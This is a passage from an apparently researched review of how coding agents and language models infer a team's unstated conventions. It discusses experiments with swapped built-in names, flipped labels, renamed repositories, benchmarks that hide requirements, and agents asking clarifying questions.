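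Zhu and colleagues also point out that code records what developers chose but rarely why. A repository may return identification numbers as text because another program requires it, or because the first developer preferred it. Changing the format would break something only in the first case, but the examples look the same in both, so an agent could not tell which case it was in by seeing more of them.

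### Rare rules and decisions outside the code

Some conventions apply too rarely for counting to reveal them. If a product has two screens that delete a customer account, and both make the user type the account's name first, the pattern has a z statistic of only 0.5, even though it may be one of the product's most important rules.

A language model can sometimes infer a belief from one example. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) built Creed, which extends the 2001 approach this way. Creed gives a model a single function and prompts it to identify what the code does, what the developer must have assumed, whether the assumption is reasonable and when it would fail. One sign-in function returned the same error for an unknown user as for a wrong password, and Creed inferred that the developer wanted to hide which accounts existed.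 It then found that the function did extra work only when the user existed, so an attacker could tell the two cases apart by timing the reply.

Creed correctly explained 39 of 50 recent security flaws. Liu and Böhme judged that 21 of the 50 could not be expressed as the kind of general pattern that earlier checkers used, and Creed found 15 of these. It produced about eight findings for every known flaw it identified, though some of the other findings were also real flaws. Its success depends on using knowledge of ordinary security practice to infer what a developer was probably trying to do, and there is no comparable body of knowledge for inferring what a team means by a box icon.

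Even when a convention has plenty of examples, the current code may not show whether the team is adopting it or abandoning it. *Learning to Commit* (2026) argues for learning from a project's history because the latest version of the code doesn't show the changes that led to it. Its system draws reusable lessons from past changes and applies them to new requests. In tests on later changes to one well-maintained repository, this made the agent's work fit the project better.

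A repository's history omits whatever developers corrected before committing a change to the shared code. Allamanis and colleagues found that 4% of 1,000 commit messages from open-source projects mentioned a change made to follow a convention, while 38% of Microsoft code reviews discussed a convention. The two samples came from different organisations, and developers don't always mention such corrections, but the gap suggests that much of the enforcement happens during review. A name that a reviewer rejected may never reach the repository. DesignHunter, the tool described in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026), looks for this evidence in review discussions. It uses a language model to extract individual design suggestions, checks later changes to see whether the author adopted each one, and combines recurring suggestions into general rules.

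Other decisions may appear in none of these places. One flaw that Creed missed was in a file-sharing program that checked only whether a user had permission to share a file. The application's policy was that users could share only files they were allowed to download, so the program should have checked for both permissions. Liu and Böhme concluded that Creed could not have inferred this from the code, because a program that treats sharing and downloading as separate rights would be just as reasonable. An agent that writes the next sharing function needs somebody to tell it the policy.

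## Experiments that change what a label means

When an agent names a new function `fetch_invoice` in a repository full of `fetch_` functions, it may have learned the prefix from the repository or from training, and the name would be the same either way. Researchers can distinguish the two sources by giving a familiar label a new meaning, so that a model relying on its training answers differently from one following the local evidence.

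### Two Python names exchanged

Python has a built-in function called `len`, which counts the items in something, and another called `print`, which displays things on the screen. Programmers can redefine both, and this short program exchanges them:

```python
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

After the first line, `print` counts and `len` displays, so the missing body should be `len(print(x))`. The usual `print(len(x))` would display `x` and then crash, because the display call returns `None` and Python can't count the items in `None`.

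Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, built 1,000 problems like this one from functions in public Python repositories. For each function, they chose two built-in names and added a line that swapped them. A model then compared the original function body, which was now wrong, with a copy in which the two names were swapped, which was now right. The model was correct if it gave the right body the higher probability.

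Every model tested this way preferred the wrong body every time. In two families of general text models, OPT and GPT-3, the larger models preferred it more strongly. Researchers call this inverse scaling, because models usually improve as they grow. Models trained on code showed no clear trend. Chat models saw both versions of each program and had to pick the correct one. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded less than 4% of the time, and two of Anthropic's Claude models 10% to 18%. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the models' habits biased them toward the wrong version.

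Some of the models' preference for the wrong body could come from remembering its text rather than from a fixed idea of what `len` means. The wrong body was real code that the models may have seen in training, while the right body was an edited copy that nobody had published.

### Flipped and meaningless labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) used examples in the prompt to change what labels meant. In one task, a model had to label sentences as positive or negative. The prompt gave 16 examples of each kind with the labels reversed, so that praise was "negative" and criticism "positive", and then a new sentence to label. The researchers scored the answers against the ordinary labels, so a model that ignored the examples would keep its usual accuracy, and one that followed them would fall below 50%.

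Small models hardly changed their answers, while large ones often reversed them. The average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 across the tasks fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it gave the reversed label 77.5% of the time.

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no usual meaning in these tasks. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, so they had evidently relied more on the words "positive" and "negative" than on the examples. Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, made Google's PaLM models better at learning "foo" and "bar" but worse at following reversed labels. Answers were scored against the original labels, so a model that followed the reversed ones scored below the level of guessing. The ordinary PaLM models scored as low as 31%, while the tuned versions never fell below that level.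 This matters for coding agents because their models have generally had instruction tuning or similar training.

Larger models therefore did better in one study and worse in the other. Size alone can't explain this, because text-davinci-002 was tested in both. It preferred the wrong Python body every time, yet it usually followed reversed labels. Wei and colleagues gave it 32 examples of the new labels in use, while Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave it one line that announced the exchange and no examples. The answers also differed in length, since a label is only a word or two, while a function body is a long stretch of familiar text that can pull the model towards the usual version. A larger model probably has a stronger bias towards familiar patterns and also learns better from examples, so the result depends on how much evidence the prompt provides.

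Later studies disagree about small models. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models gave the reversed label for 51.6% of one set of reviews and 52.6% of another, about as often as random guessing would. Their "semantic override rate" had to be zero, though the paper emphasises it as a result, because it counts answers that match both the true label and its reverse, which is impossible with only two labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that every model it tested could learn reversed labels in tasks about understanding a text, including two models with just over a billion parameters. Small size makes learning reversed labels harder, but doesn't seem to prevent it.

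### Reasoning models and redefined operators

Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, have done much better at following redefinitions. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave models programs in a small language similar to C, together with the language's complete formal rules. In one version they exchanged the meanings of familiar operators, so that `+` subtracted and `<` meant "greater than". In another they replaced the operators and keywords with letters from Caucasian Albanian, a script that models rarely encounter. The models had to predict the final value of every variable. These are results for short programs written by people:

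| Model | Usual meanings | Exchanged meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted to reason in steps | 75% | 3% | 56% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 71% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |

For every model here except Gemini, swapping the meanings of familiar symbols did more harm than introducing unfamiliar ones. A model has no habitual response to an unfamiliar letter, so it has to look up the rule, whereas `+` immediately triggers a habitual answer. By the same reasoning, a team that gives `get_` an unusual local meaning may cause agents more trouble than a team that invents its own prefix.

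In a preliminary test, most of the models matched rules to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly, even with exchanged meanings. They failed when they had to apply the rules throughout a program. Performance also fell sharply as programs got longer. On computer-generated programs with a median of 794 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% with the usual meanings and 26% with exchanged ones.

A follow-up study seems to reverse the order of difficulty. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, asked open models only whether a program would run and, if not, which rule it broke. On programs written by people, the median drop in accuracy was 19 percentage points with exchanged meanings and 32 with new symbols. This is probably because of the five kinds of error they used, which included division by zero and a `break`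 or `continue` outside a loop. The exchange did not change `break` or `continue`, and division by zero was the only one of the five errors that directly involved an operator whose meaning had changed. The new symbols did replace `break` and `continue`, and models had particular difficulty spotting when these were outside a loop. One of the strongest models, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, still did worse with exchanged meanings, scoring 77% with them and 98% with new symbols in one of the two notations.

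The way a rule is written also matters. QwQ 32B scored 71% with exchanged operators when the rules were in one formal notation and 7% when they were in the other. *Code over Words* (2026) reports a similar effect in a game with altered rules. When the rules were in ordinary prose, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model followed the usual meanings more than the 8-billion-parameter one did. The larger model did much better when the same kind of rule was written as variable assignments in code. A team with an unusual convention might therefore benefit from expressing it in code as well as in documentation, though this result comes from one game and one family of models.

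These tests show that a model can set aside a very strong habit, at least in a short program. They don't directly repeat the 2023 experiment, because they supply every rule of the language, whereas the Python problems had only one line. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro both date from 2025, and newer models may cope better with long programs too.

### Code without its names

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced meaningful names in Python programs without changing what the programs did. They used four kinds of replacement: plain placeholders such as `var1`, strings that are hard to tell apart, words from unrelated fields such as medicine, and misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers.

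One set of programs consisted of classes, which are groups of related functions, with descriptive names. The other contained solutions to programming competitions, where names are often a single letter. Models either summarised the code or predicted its output. The table shows accuracy before and after the change of names, using the hard-to-distinguish strings for the prediction tasks:

| Task | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder 480B | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
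|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a class | 87.3 → 58.7 | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 76.7 | 86.2 → 66.4 |
| Summarise each function in a class | 65.9 → 44.6 | 55.9 → 49.6 | 56.2 → 51.9 | 56.0 → 48.1 |
| Summarise a competition solution | 73.4 → 70.1 | 87.7 → 82.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 77.5 → 78.2 |
| Predict a class's output | 76.6 → 74.7 | 92.6 → 87.3 | 90.0 → 69.3 | 81.1 → 72.0 |
| Predict a competition solution's output | 82.9 → 68.7 | 99.3 → 88.4 | 99.3 → 91.8 | 80.2 → 56.4 |

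Among the summarising tasks, the renaming hurt class summaries most. GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper class from its original code, but after the renaming it described the grid updates line by line without identifying their purpose. In the competition solutions, the purpose was usually clear from the algorithm. For example, a function that makes a string read the same in both directions is recognisable whatever its variables are called. Interface conventions are closer to the Minesweeper case, because little in the code that draws a box icon explains why the team chose a box.

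The drop in output prediction is more surprising, because names don't affect what these programs do. Le and colleagues suspected that familiar names helped models recall answers from training. To test this, they gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model returned the output for the original input. On the competition solutions, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, five times with the hard-to-distinguish strings and twice with misleading names. These counts are small, but they support the suspicion.

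Memory probably doesn't explain the whole drop. All four models predicted the output of competition solutions better when the names were misleading than when they were strings such as a long row of ones. If lost meaning were the main problem, misleading names should have done at least as much harm. The models may have had trouble telling the similar strings apart, as a person would.

### Understanding a partner's name and adopting it

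An agent can understand a local name and still not use it. Reference games, like the one in which "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" became "martini", let researchers test these abilities separately. The listener has to understand the partner's shortened name, while the speaker has to settle on one and keep using it.

*Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) tested five models that could process images. Each game had four similar pictures and six rounds, and the speaker described every picture once per round. When a model was the listener, it received messages from 54 recorded games between people. In a version that showed the pictures only at the start, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus improved until they chose correctly every time. Without the earlier rounds, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 83.8% as the messages grew shorter, so it needed the history to understand the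 short names. However, each picture kept the same letter throughout the version with the perfect scores, so a model could have learned which words went with which letter without looking at the pictures again. When the pictures changed places each time, GPT-4 improved only slightly.

The same models were poor speakers. With only the basic instructions, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude made their messages longer as the game went on. When Hua and Artzi told the models to shorten their messages, the models did, but they kept introducing new words. They settled on short, stable names only when the instructions told them in detail to reuse words from their earlier messages and to keep a message unchanged once it could get no shorter.

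In software, the more relevant failure is using a different word for the same meaning. An agent might correctly treat `fetch_invoice` as a network call, then name its own network function `retrieve_receipt`. The next developer may wonder whether `retrieve_` means something different from `fetch_`. A test in which agents only explain existing code would miss this failure.

Using the same words as a partner is also weak evidence that an agent has learned from that partner. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5 agents describe abstract shapes to each other, and compared them with recordings of people. They also made artificial pairs by matching a round from one game with a round about the same shape from another game. If partners develop shared names by talking to each other, real pairs should share more words than artificial ones.

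In real pairs of people, about one in five turns contained a term that both partners used, while such terms were rare in artificial pairs. For the agents, the share was about 98% in both real and artificial pairs, because their descriptions were so long and similar that any two agents overlapped. People arrived at names like "the batman", while an agent might write "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch". The agents still succeeded in 95% of rounds, so their success didn't depend on forming conventions.

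The agents had less opportunity to develop short names because their games averaged 20 rounds, compared with 78 for people. Nothing in the game penalised long messages, either. Other models may also behave differently. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that models can form conventions but do not form them with people.

The corresponding test for coding agents is to change the repository's convention and see whether the agent's choice changes with it. Zhu and colleagues found that the choices of the agents they tested did change with the convention when all six existing examples agreed.

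Training can improve how models speak. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes speakers trained on simulated games between models. After training, they used fewer words as a game with a person went on. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) instead used examples from natural human conversations. Its models became better at forming conventions in reference games, although they had not trained on such games. Models can therefore learn to form conventions, but ordinary training seems to have encouraged this too little.

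Reference games may make coding agents look worse than they are. A speaker in these games has to invent a short name and notice when the partner has accepted it, while a coding agent can copy a name already in the repository.

### When local evidence overrides a habit

The odds calculation used earlier for `fetch_` gives a rough estimate of how many examples a model should need. Suppose each example is twice as likely under the local meaning of a label as under the usual one. If the initial odds favor the usual meaning by a thousand to one, ten independent examples bring them to about even, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the initial odds are a million to one, it takes twenty. A far stronger habit therefore requires only moderately more evidence, as long as the model gives every example its full weight.

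Real models partly fit this picture. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a language model learned reversed labels for financial news, but it needed substantially more examples than to take on a persona. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), LLaMa and Falcon models usually still did significantly worse with reversed labels than with ordinary ones, even with the largest number of examples used for each task.

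This helps explain why six examples were enough for Zhu and colleagues' agents, which were choosing between options such as `completed` and `is_completed`. Both are common in other projects, so the agents' habit was probably weak. The usual meanings of `len` and `+` are nearly universal. Prefixes such as `fetch_` and `get_` are probably in between, because programmers elsewhere use them in several ways.

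A definition should outweigh any number of examples. After Python runs the line that swaps `len` and `print`, `len` prints and `print` returns a length, so an agent doesn't need to estimate what either name means. Similarly, the code of a function called `get_customer` shows whether it contacts a server, whatever the prefix usually means. An agent can avoid many mistakes by reading a function's code before calling it, though that won't tell it how to name a new function.

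### Renamed repositories and real ones

Teams on ordinary projects may narrow or shift a familiar meaning, for example by reserving `fetch_` for network calls, but they don't make `+` subtract. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary practice by consistently changing the projects' own names to other plausible words across entire real repositories. For example, the class `QuerySet` became `LedgerSuite`, and other names containing "Query" could use "Ledger" too. The agents worked with the new names while the original program ran underneath.

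The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in open-source Python projects. Renaming alone had these effects:

| Model | Solved with original names | Solved with new names | Change in number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | +63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | +33% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | +112% |

The agents still solved most of the problems they had solved before, but navigating the repository took more effort. Chen and colleagues also combined the renaming with rewording the problem, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it. With all four changes, the two models they analysed spent more than 80% of their extra actions exploring the repository rather than editing or testing. In one case involving Django, a web framework, an agent took 217 actions to reach the same fix it had previously reached in 37.

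Some of the performance the models lost had come from memorizing the problems. Before the main experiment, the researchers revealed each problem to the models a little at a time. For more than 65% of the problems, each model produced specific details that it had not yet received, such as the names of the affected files. The researchers then applied all four changes to 110 problems published after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the changes, and used only 8% more actions with the changes.

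This suggests that unfamiliar names do less harm when a model has no memory of the project, as would be true of most private codebases. But 19 is a small number. On the older problems, the four changes together cut GPT-5.4-mini's successes by about a quarter. The same proportion here would be four or five problems, a difference that chance could hide.

Even these renamed repositories test only part of the agent's job. The scoring checked whether the fix worked, but not whether any names the agent added suited the project. The renaming was also perfectly consistent, while real repositories contain old names, exceptions and parts written by different teams. In most of the other experiments, the prompt already included the new rule or a set of examples, whereas an agent in a real repository has to notice that a local meaning exists and then look for it.

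Mistakes are also harder to notice in practice. A program that uses the swapped `len` and `print` in the ordinary way soon crashes, so an agent that can run it can see that something is wrong. A misnamed network function causes no such crash, so the agent depends on a reviewer or a naming check to catch the mistake.

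## Benchmarks that withhold part of the requirement

A benchmark can check agents' work as a reviewer does, but on a larger scale. Researchers give an agent a task but leave out a requirement, then run hidden tests on the result or compare it with a reference that people have checked. An agent that meets the missing requirement may have inferred it, guessed it or remembered it from training. Some benchmarks also let the agent ask about it. How far the results apply to conventions depends on what the researchers left out and whether the agent had any way to find it.

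### Fair and unfair omissions

*Relic* (2026) sets the rule that researchers may hide test cases but not the requirements behind them. If a specification calls for a program that reads any valid JSON file, a hidden test with a new JSON file is fair. But if it calls for two formats and the hidden tests include a third, the researchers have added a requirement the agent could not have known about.

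This rule would forbid any test of unstated conventions if the request were the only specification. A workable version for conventions would allow the request to omit a requirement that the agent can recover from another available source, such as the code.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on hidden tests that enforce requirements missing from the problem description. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, all of which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. In 35.5% of the reviewed problems, the tests accepted only particular implementation details that the description had left open. In another 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the description never mentioned.

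One of these problems comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The description asks for type information to appear in a diagram, but the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`. An agent could produce the right diagram and still fail because it named its function `read_annotation`. Even if it knew the project favoured the prefix `get_`, it would still have to guess the word `annotation`.

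A model can pass such a test if it remembers the project. A Django problem required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. While working on it, GPT-5.2 noted that this parameter might have been added in Django 4.1 or 4.2. The model solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. A benchmark that requires unguessable names partly tests memory, and a high score is poor evidence that an agent could infer the names a private team uses.

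Tests can also be too lenient. *TestJack* audited 4,487 runs that had passed the tests of five benchmarks and found that 34.4% violated a requirement of the task. A requirement had to be stated in the prompt or follow from the prompt together with the repository's documented behaviour. The audit accepted a new test only if it checked such a requirement and the reference solution passed it. Agents were free to differ from the reference solution on choices the task left open. An undocumented prefix would probably count as one of those choices, so even this stricter audit would accept a network function called `get_record`.

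### Requirements reconstructed from finished changes

Zhou and colleagues built their benchmark, SWE-RPG, from requests that were already incomplete when people wrote them, so it reflects what people actually leave out. They collected more than 2,000 requests from software projects, each paired with the change that developers eventually merged, or accepted into the shared code. They kept the 163 pairs, from 31 repositories, that passed all their checks.

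A language model used the merged changes to reconstruct what had been omitted, and wrote each omission as a question and answer. Another model checked the evidence for each answer before the researchers' review.

The earlier example, a fix to the import of tab-separated files, comes from OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up data. The developers changed two settings in the code that reads these files. The implicit requirement, to leave comma-separated files alone, has nothing to do with convention. An agent could meet it through ordinary caution, since the user had complained only about tab-separated files.

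This method relies on hindsight. A merged change shows one solution that the developers accepted, but they might have accepted others, so some of the reconstructed requirements may not have been necessary. Zhou and colleagues tried to limit this problem by removing answers that revealed implementation details.

They sorted the implicit points into six categories:

| Category | Average per task | Share of all points |
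|---|---|---|
| Functional intent | 1.21 | 27% |
| Interfaces and protocols | 0.99 | 22% |
| Technical context | 0.72 | 16% |
| Business semantics | 0.60 | 13% |
| Meaning of data structures | 0.54 | 12% |
| Code structure and naming conventions | 0.47 | 10% |
| Total | 4.53 | 100% |

"Interfaces" here mainly means how parts of a program exchange information, not what users see on a screen. No task had more than one point about structure and naming, so an average of 0.47 means about 77 tasks had one and 86 had none.

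Zhou and colleagues then tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, each with six models. A run succeeded if the agent's change passed the tests for the new behaviour and broke none of the old ones. On average 31.5% of runs succeeded, and the best combination reached 49.7%. For every failed run, GPT-5.6 Sol read a record of the agent's work and identified the earliest stage at which the agent had gone wrong. Missed requirements were the most common cause of failure for most combinations, accounting for 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs. Poor plans accounted for 5.5% to 17.8%, and faulty code for 7.4% to 37.4%.

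These figures mostly concern omissions other than conventions. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many failures each category caused, but if every implicit point were equally likely to cause a failure, structure and naming would account for about a tenth of the requirement failures, or 2.5% to 4.8% of all runs. The true share could be higher, because agents did relatively badly on these points. Claude Code covered 54.2% of them, its lowest score in any category, and Codex covered 42.0%. The share could also be lower, because a program that contains an unconventional name will usually still pass its tests.

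The rule of blaming the earliest mistake also favours missed requirements as the explanation, because an agent that misses a requirement and then writes faulty code counts only as having missed the requirement. The judge's attributions may also be hard to compare across programs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded about as often in Codex (40.5%) as in Claude Code (39.3%), but the judge attributed 26.4% of runs to missed requirements in Codex and 40.5% in Claude Code. The two programs may lead the model to make different mistakes, or they may leave different amounts of evidence for the judge to read. The judge agreed with people on 46 of the 50 failures they checked.

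What a benchmark's tasks leave out also depends on where the tasks come from. *Asking What Matters* (2026) classified the information missing from 112 vague problem reports in SWE-bench Verified. Information about the error itself was missing most often, from 65% of the reports. People who report a bug often forget the error message, while a colleague who asks for a new button is more likely to leave out which icon the team uses. A benchmark made from bug reports will therefore contain few tests of interface conventions.

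### Hidden rules in short programming problems

In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) wrote complete descriptions of 49 short programming problems from a public collection. They then removed some of the constraints and turned each removed constraint into a hidden test. The model saw only the shortened description and one test, which it could pass without knowing the removed constraints.

They measured the result with an Intent Violation Rate, which for each problem is

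IVR = (solutions that pass the visible test but fail a hidden one) / (solutions that pass the visible test).

If all five solutions to a problem pass the visible test and three of them fail a hidden one, the problem's violation rate is 60%. The overall rate is the average across problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the visible tests 94.3% of the time and had a violation rate of 54.5%. GPT-4.1 passed them 92.7% of the time and had a violation rate of 63.5%.

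Four of the problems show what the rate measures:

| What the model was asked to do | Hidden requirement | Solutions that violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Return the unique elements of a list | Sort them in ascending order | All |
| Return the prime factors of a number | List them in ascending order | None |
| Return a sorted copy of a list | Sort in descending order if the first and last elements add up to an even number | All |
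| Swap capital and small letters, leaving other characters unchanged | Reverse the text if it contains no letters | All |

The last requirement cannot be inferred from the prompt. Under any sensible reading of the instruction, the function should return "1234" when given "1234", but the hidden test requires "4321". The rule about even sums is just as hard to guess. A model that inferred the user's intentions perfectly would still fail both tests, so these violations are not evidence of a weakness in the models.

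Sorting the unique elements is a fairer test, because a programmer might well guess that rule. But keeping the elements in their original order is also common, and the list in the visible test was already sorted, so both rules gave the same answer. Similarly, a set of network functions cannot show whether `fetch_` also covers files. An agent could have worked out which rule applied in a repository where every similar function returned a sorted list, but these problems came without a repository.

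The prime factors task has the opposite problem. The usual method finds the smallest factor first, so a model can satisfy the hidden ordering requirement without considering order. Passing is therefore weak evidence that the model inferred the requirement.

For 45 of 47 problems with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 42 of 46 with GPT-4.1, the solutions that passed the visible test either all violated a hidden requirement or none did. Haing and colleagues conclude that violations are systematic. That seems right, but the choice of problems could produce the same pattern. If a hidden rule goes against what any programmer would do by default, every solution will break it, and if it matches the default, every solution will follow it. The overall violation rate then depends mainly on how many problems of each type the benchmark includes.

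Haing and colleagues call the rate a relative diagnostic and acknowledge that one person's judgement defined what the developer intended. The rate could help compare models on the same problems, but 49 problems are too few to separate these two models, whose 95% confidence intervals (40.4% to 68.1% and 50.0% to 76.5%) overlap widely. For studying conventions, it would be more useful to give the shortened prompts to several programmers and keep only the requirements that most of them supplied without being asked.

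### Team decisions in and out of the code

In *Context-Augmented Code Generation*, Dillon and Varanasi (2026) gave the agent a whole application to read. They recorded 15 decisions by an imaginary team, only some of which the agent could discover in the code. Both researchers work at Brief, and their experiment tested the company's product, which stores a team's decisions and supplies them to coding agents.

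One of the eight tasks was to add a button for exporting analytics data. The request described what the button should do but not three of the team's decisions:

- The button should have the "secondary" style, because the team kept the "primary" style for actions that change data.
- The agent should use a component called `DateRangePicker` and not the older `CalendarRange`, which one file still used.
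- The export had to go through a function called `withAuditLog`, which keeps a record for security audits.

The button style is fully a convention, because the team could have swapped the two styles. The audit record is not fully a convention, because the auditors need it regardless of what the developers expect of one another.

Claude Code alone earned 19 of the 41 available points, or 46%. With Brief it earned 39, or 95%. Dillon and Varanasi weighted each decision from 1 to 3, with 1 for style conventions and 3 for compliance and security. Decisions with a weight of 1 account for only 3 of the 41 points, so the overall scores depend little on conventions such as the button style.

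Their breakdown by decision is more informative. Without Brief, the agent did as follows:

| Could the agent see the decision in the code? | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| Yes | 8 of 11 |
| Partly | 2 of 6 |
| No | 0 of 2 |

The agent chose the right style for both buttons. One was a bulk-delete button, for which a code comment described the "destructive" style. The agent also chose the newer date component, although the old one was still in use.

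Dillon and Varanasi write that the agent followed 100% of the visible decisions, but the breakdown includes three misses. In one task, the agent was asked to split a long list of users into pages. It found some helper functions for paging, concluded that the feature already existed and changed nothing. In other tasks it wrote no tests, although the project kept tests beside the code, and it may have bypassed the project's usual library for database queries. An agent can miss a recoverable requirement because it has to look for the requirement and recognise that it applies.

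The partly visible decisions are the closest to everyday work. In the bulk-delete task, the request said the application should log the action, and the code contained two logging functions. The agent used `createAuditEntry`, but the team wanted `withAuditLog` because only that one recorded the number of rows and matched the format of the compliance report. The agent could see both functions in the code, and both names sound suitable, but it could not see why the team preferred one.

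The comparison with Brief is hard to interpret because the agent with Brief also wrote a detailed specification before it started, could consult Brief while it worked, and had a time limit of 30 minutes instead of five. Dillon and Varanasi scored it on the same decisions they had stored in Brief, and had picked those decisions to produce a gap. They acknowledge all of this except the difference in time limits, and call for tests that separate the effect of the specification from that of the stored decisions. The result does agree with RepoNormBench, where a prepared guide to a project's norms also improved compliance, though by much less.

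### Whether agents ask, and what about

When an agent can't find a decision in the code, it can ask about it, and should if the expected harm from guessing outweighs the trouble of asking. According to *CONTRA* (2026), methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions. ClarifyGPT samples several programs for the same request and generates questions from differences in their behavior. It asks many unnecessary questions, presumably because programs can differ in ways the user doesn't care about.

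Comparing behaviour would also miss most naming conventions. Two programs that differ only in whether they use `fetch_invoice` or `get_invoice` behave identically, so the comparison would never lead to a question about the prefix. *CONTRA*'s own method asks better questions than ClarifyGPT, but it too looks for questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour.

In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied what agents ask about when they operate a web browser for a user. They took 74 tasks with complete instructions and had a language model rewrite each one in the words of imaginary users, such as an older person with little technical experience. The rewritten requests could omit requirements or add new ones. Average task completion fell from 0.689 to 0.441, where 1 means the agent met every original requirement. The agents could ask the simulated user up to five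 questions, but only 24% of the 609 questions they asked were about a requirement the user had left out. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question was not enough to recover the lost performance.

Other benchmarks measure how well agents ask questions once they know that something is missing. In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), the agent receives a product description with a note that it is intentionally incomplete and that a simulated user can answer questions about hidden constraints, interface details and edge cases. The agent can ask a limited number of questions, and the user gives a stock reply to vague ones. Real requests seldom come with such a warning. A colleague who asks for a remove button doesn't mention the team's rule about icons, so the agent has to suspect that one exists.

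### ReqClarifyBench and three kinds of user

*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an agent can learn from different users. Its benchmark, ReqClarifyBench, has 341 tasks that involve building a game, a small application or a website. The opening request averages 13 tokens, while the full requirements document behind it averages 193 separate requirements. A model could question a simulated user for up to 20 rounds and then had to write its own requirements document.

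Chen and colleagues gave the simulated users three styles taken from records of real conversations between developers and coding agents. "Expert nitpickers" gave precise answers, "vague requesters" left many details open, and "mind changers" revised their requirements during the conversation. Across six models, 45% of questions to expert nitpickers clarified at least one requirement, compared with 18% for vague requesters and 21% for mind changers. These percentages partly depend on how the user answers, because a good question can count as ineffective if the user answers vaguely.

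Chen and colleagues gave each document 1 point for every requirement it covered correctly, 0 for every omission and −1 for every contradiction, then averaged the points. Asking questions raised the average score from 0.212 to 0.494. But GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest document score (0.727) despite having the lowest share of effective questions (20%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest share (33%) and scored only 0.357.

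One likely explanation is that GPT-5.6 Sol filled many gaps from general knowledge, since it also scored highest when it could not ask anything. Under this scoring system, a guess raises the expected score whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. General knowledge may be enough for that when the missing requirement is, for example, that a game should display the player's score. When a convention has two equally common options, a guess is right half the time and gains nothing on average.

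The next step was to see whether better documents led to better software. Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, built the software from the short request alone, from a document that the model had written without asking questions, or from one that it had written after asking. The scores below come from the existing benchmarks that supplied the tasks:

| Type of software | Short request | Document without questions | Document after questions |
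|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.012 | 0.273 | 0.418 |
| Small applications | 0.451 | 0.543 | 0.943 |
| Websites | 0.271 | 0.384 | 0.659 |

Writing the requirements down helped even when the model had learned nothing new from the user, and asking the user questions helped further in every case. Asking accounted for most of the improvement in small applications, while writing a document accounted for more of it in games.

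When Claude Opus 5 ran inside Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol ran inside Codex, a larger share of their questions clarified something than when the same models worked on their own, but their documents scored 15.2% and 24.0% lower for the expert users. Chen and colleagues suggest that software designed for writing code may be less suited to writing requirements.

### SWE-Clar and the value of an answer

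*SWE-Clar* bases 100 tasks on real jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace that employs several of the researchers. Each job had paid at least $4,000 in total. The researchers instructed the agent to find out what was missing before coding, including how people would use the software and what its inputs and outputs should be. The results therefore show how well agents ask when told to, but not whether they would ask unprompted.

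A simulated client answered the agent's questions using the full requirements, and a second model checked each answer before the agent saw it. When the agent had finished asking, the researchers made two copies of the conversation. The agent built the software in one copy and answered test questions about the requirements in the other, so the test questions couldn't give it hints about what to build.

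To measure the value of the answers, the researchers gave two models the same tasks with different access to the requirements. The table shows the share of tasks in which the software passed every test:

| What the agent could learn | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Request and files only | 6% | 5% |
| Client's answers, before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Client's answers, before or during coding | 26% | 13% |
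| Full requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

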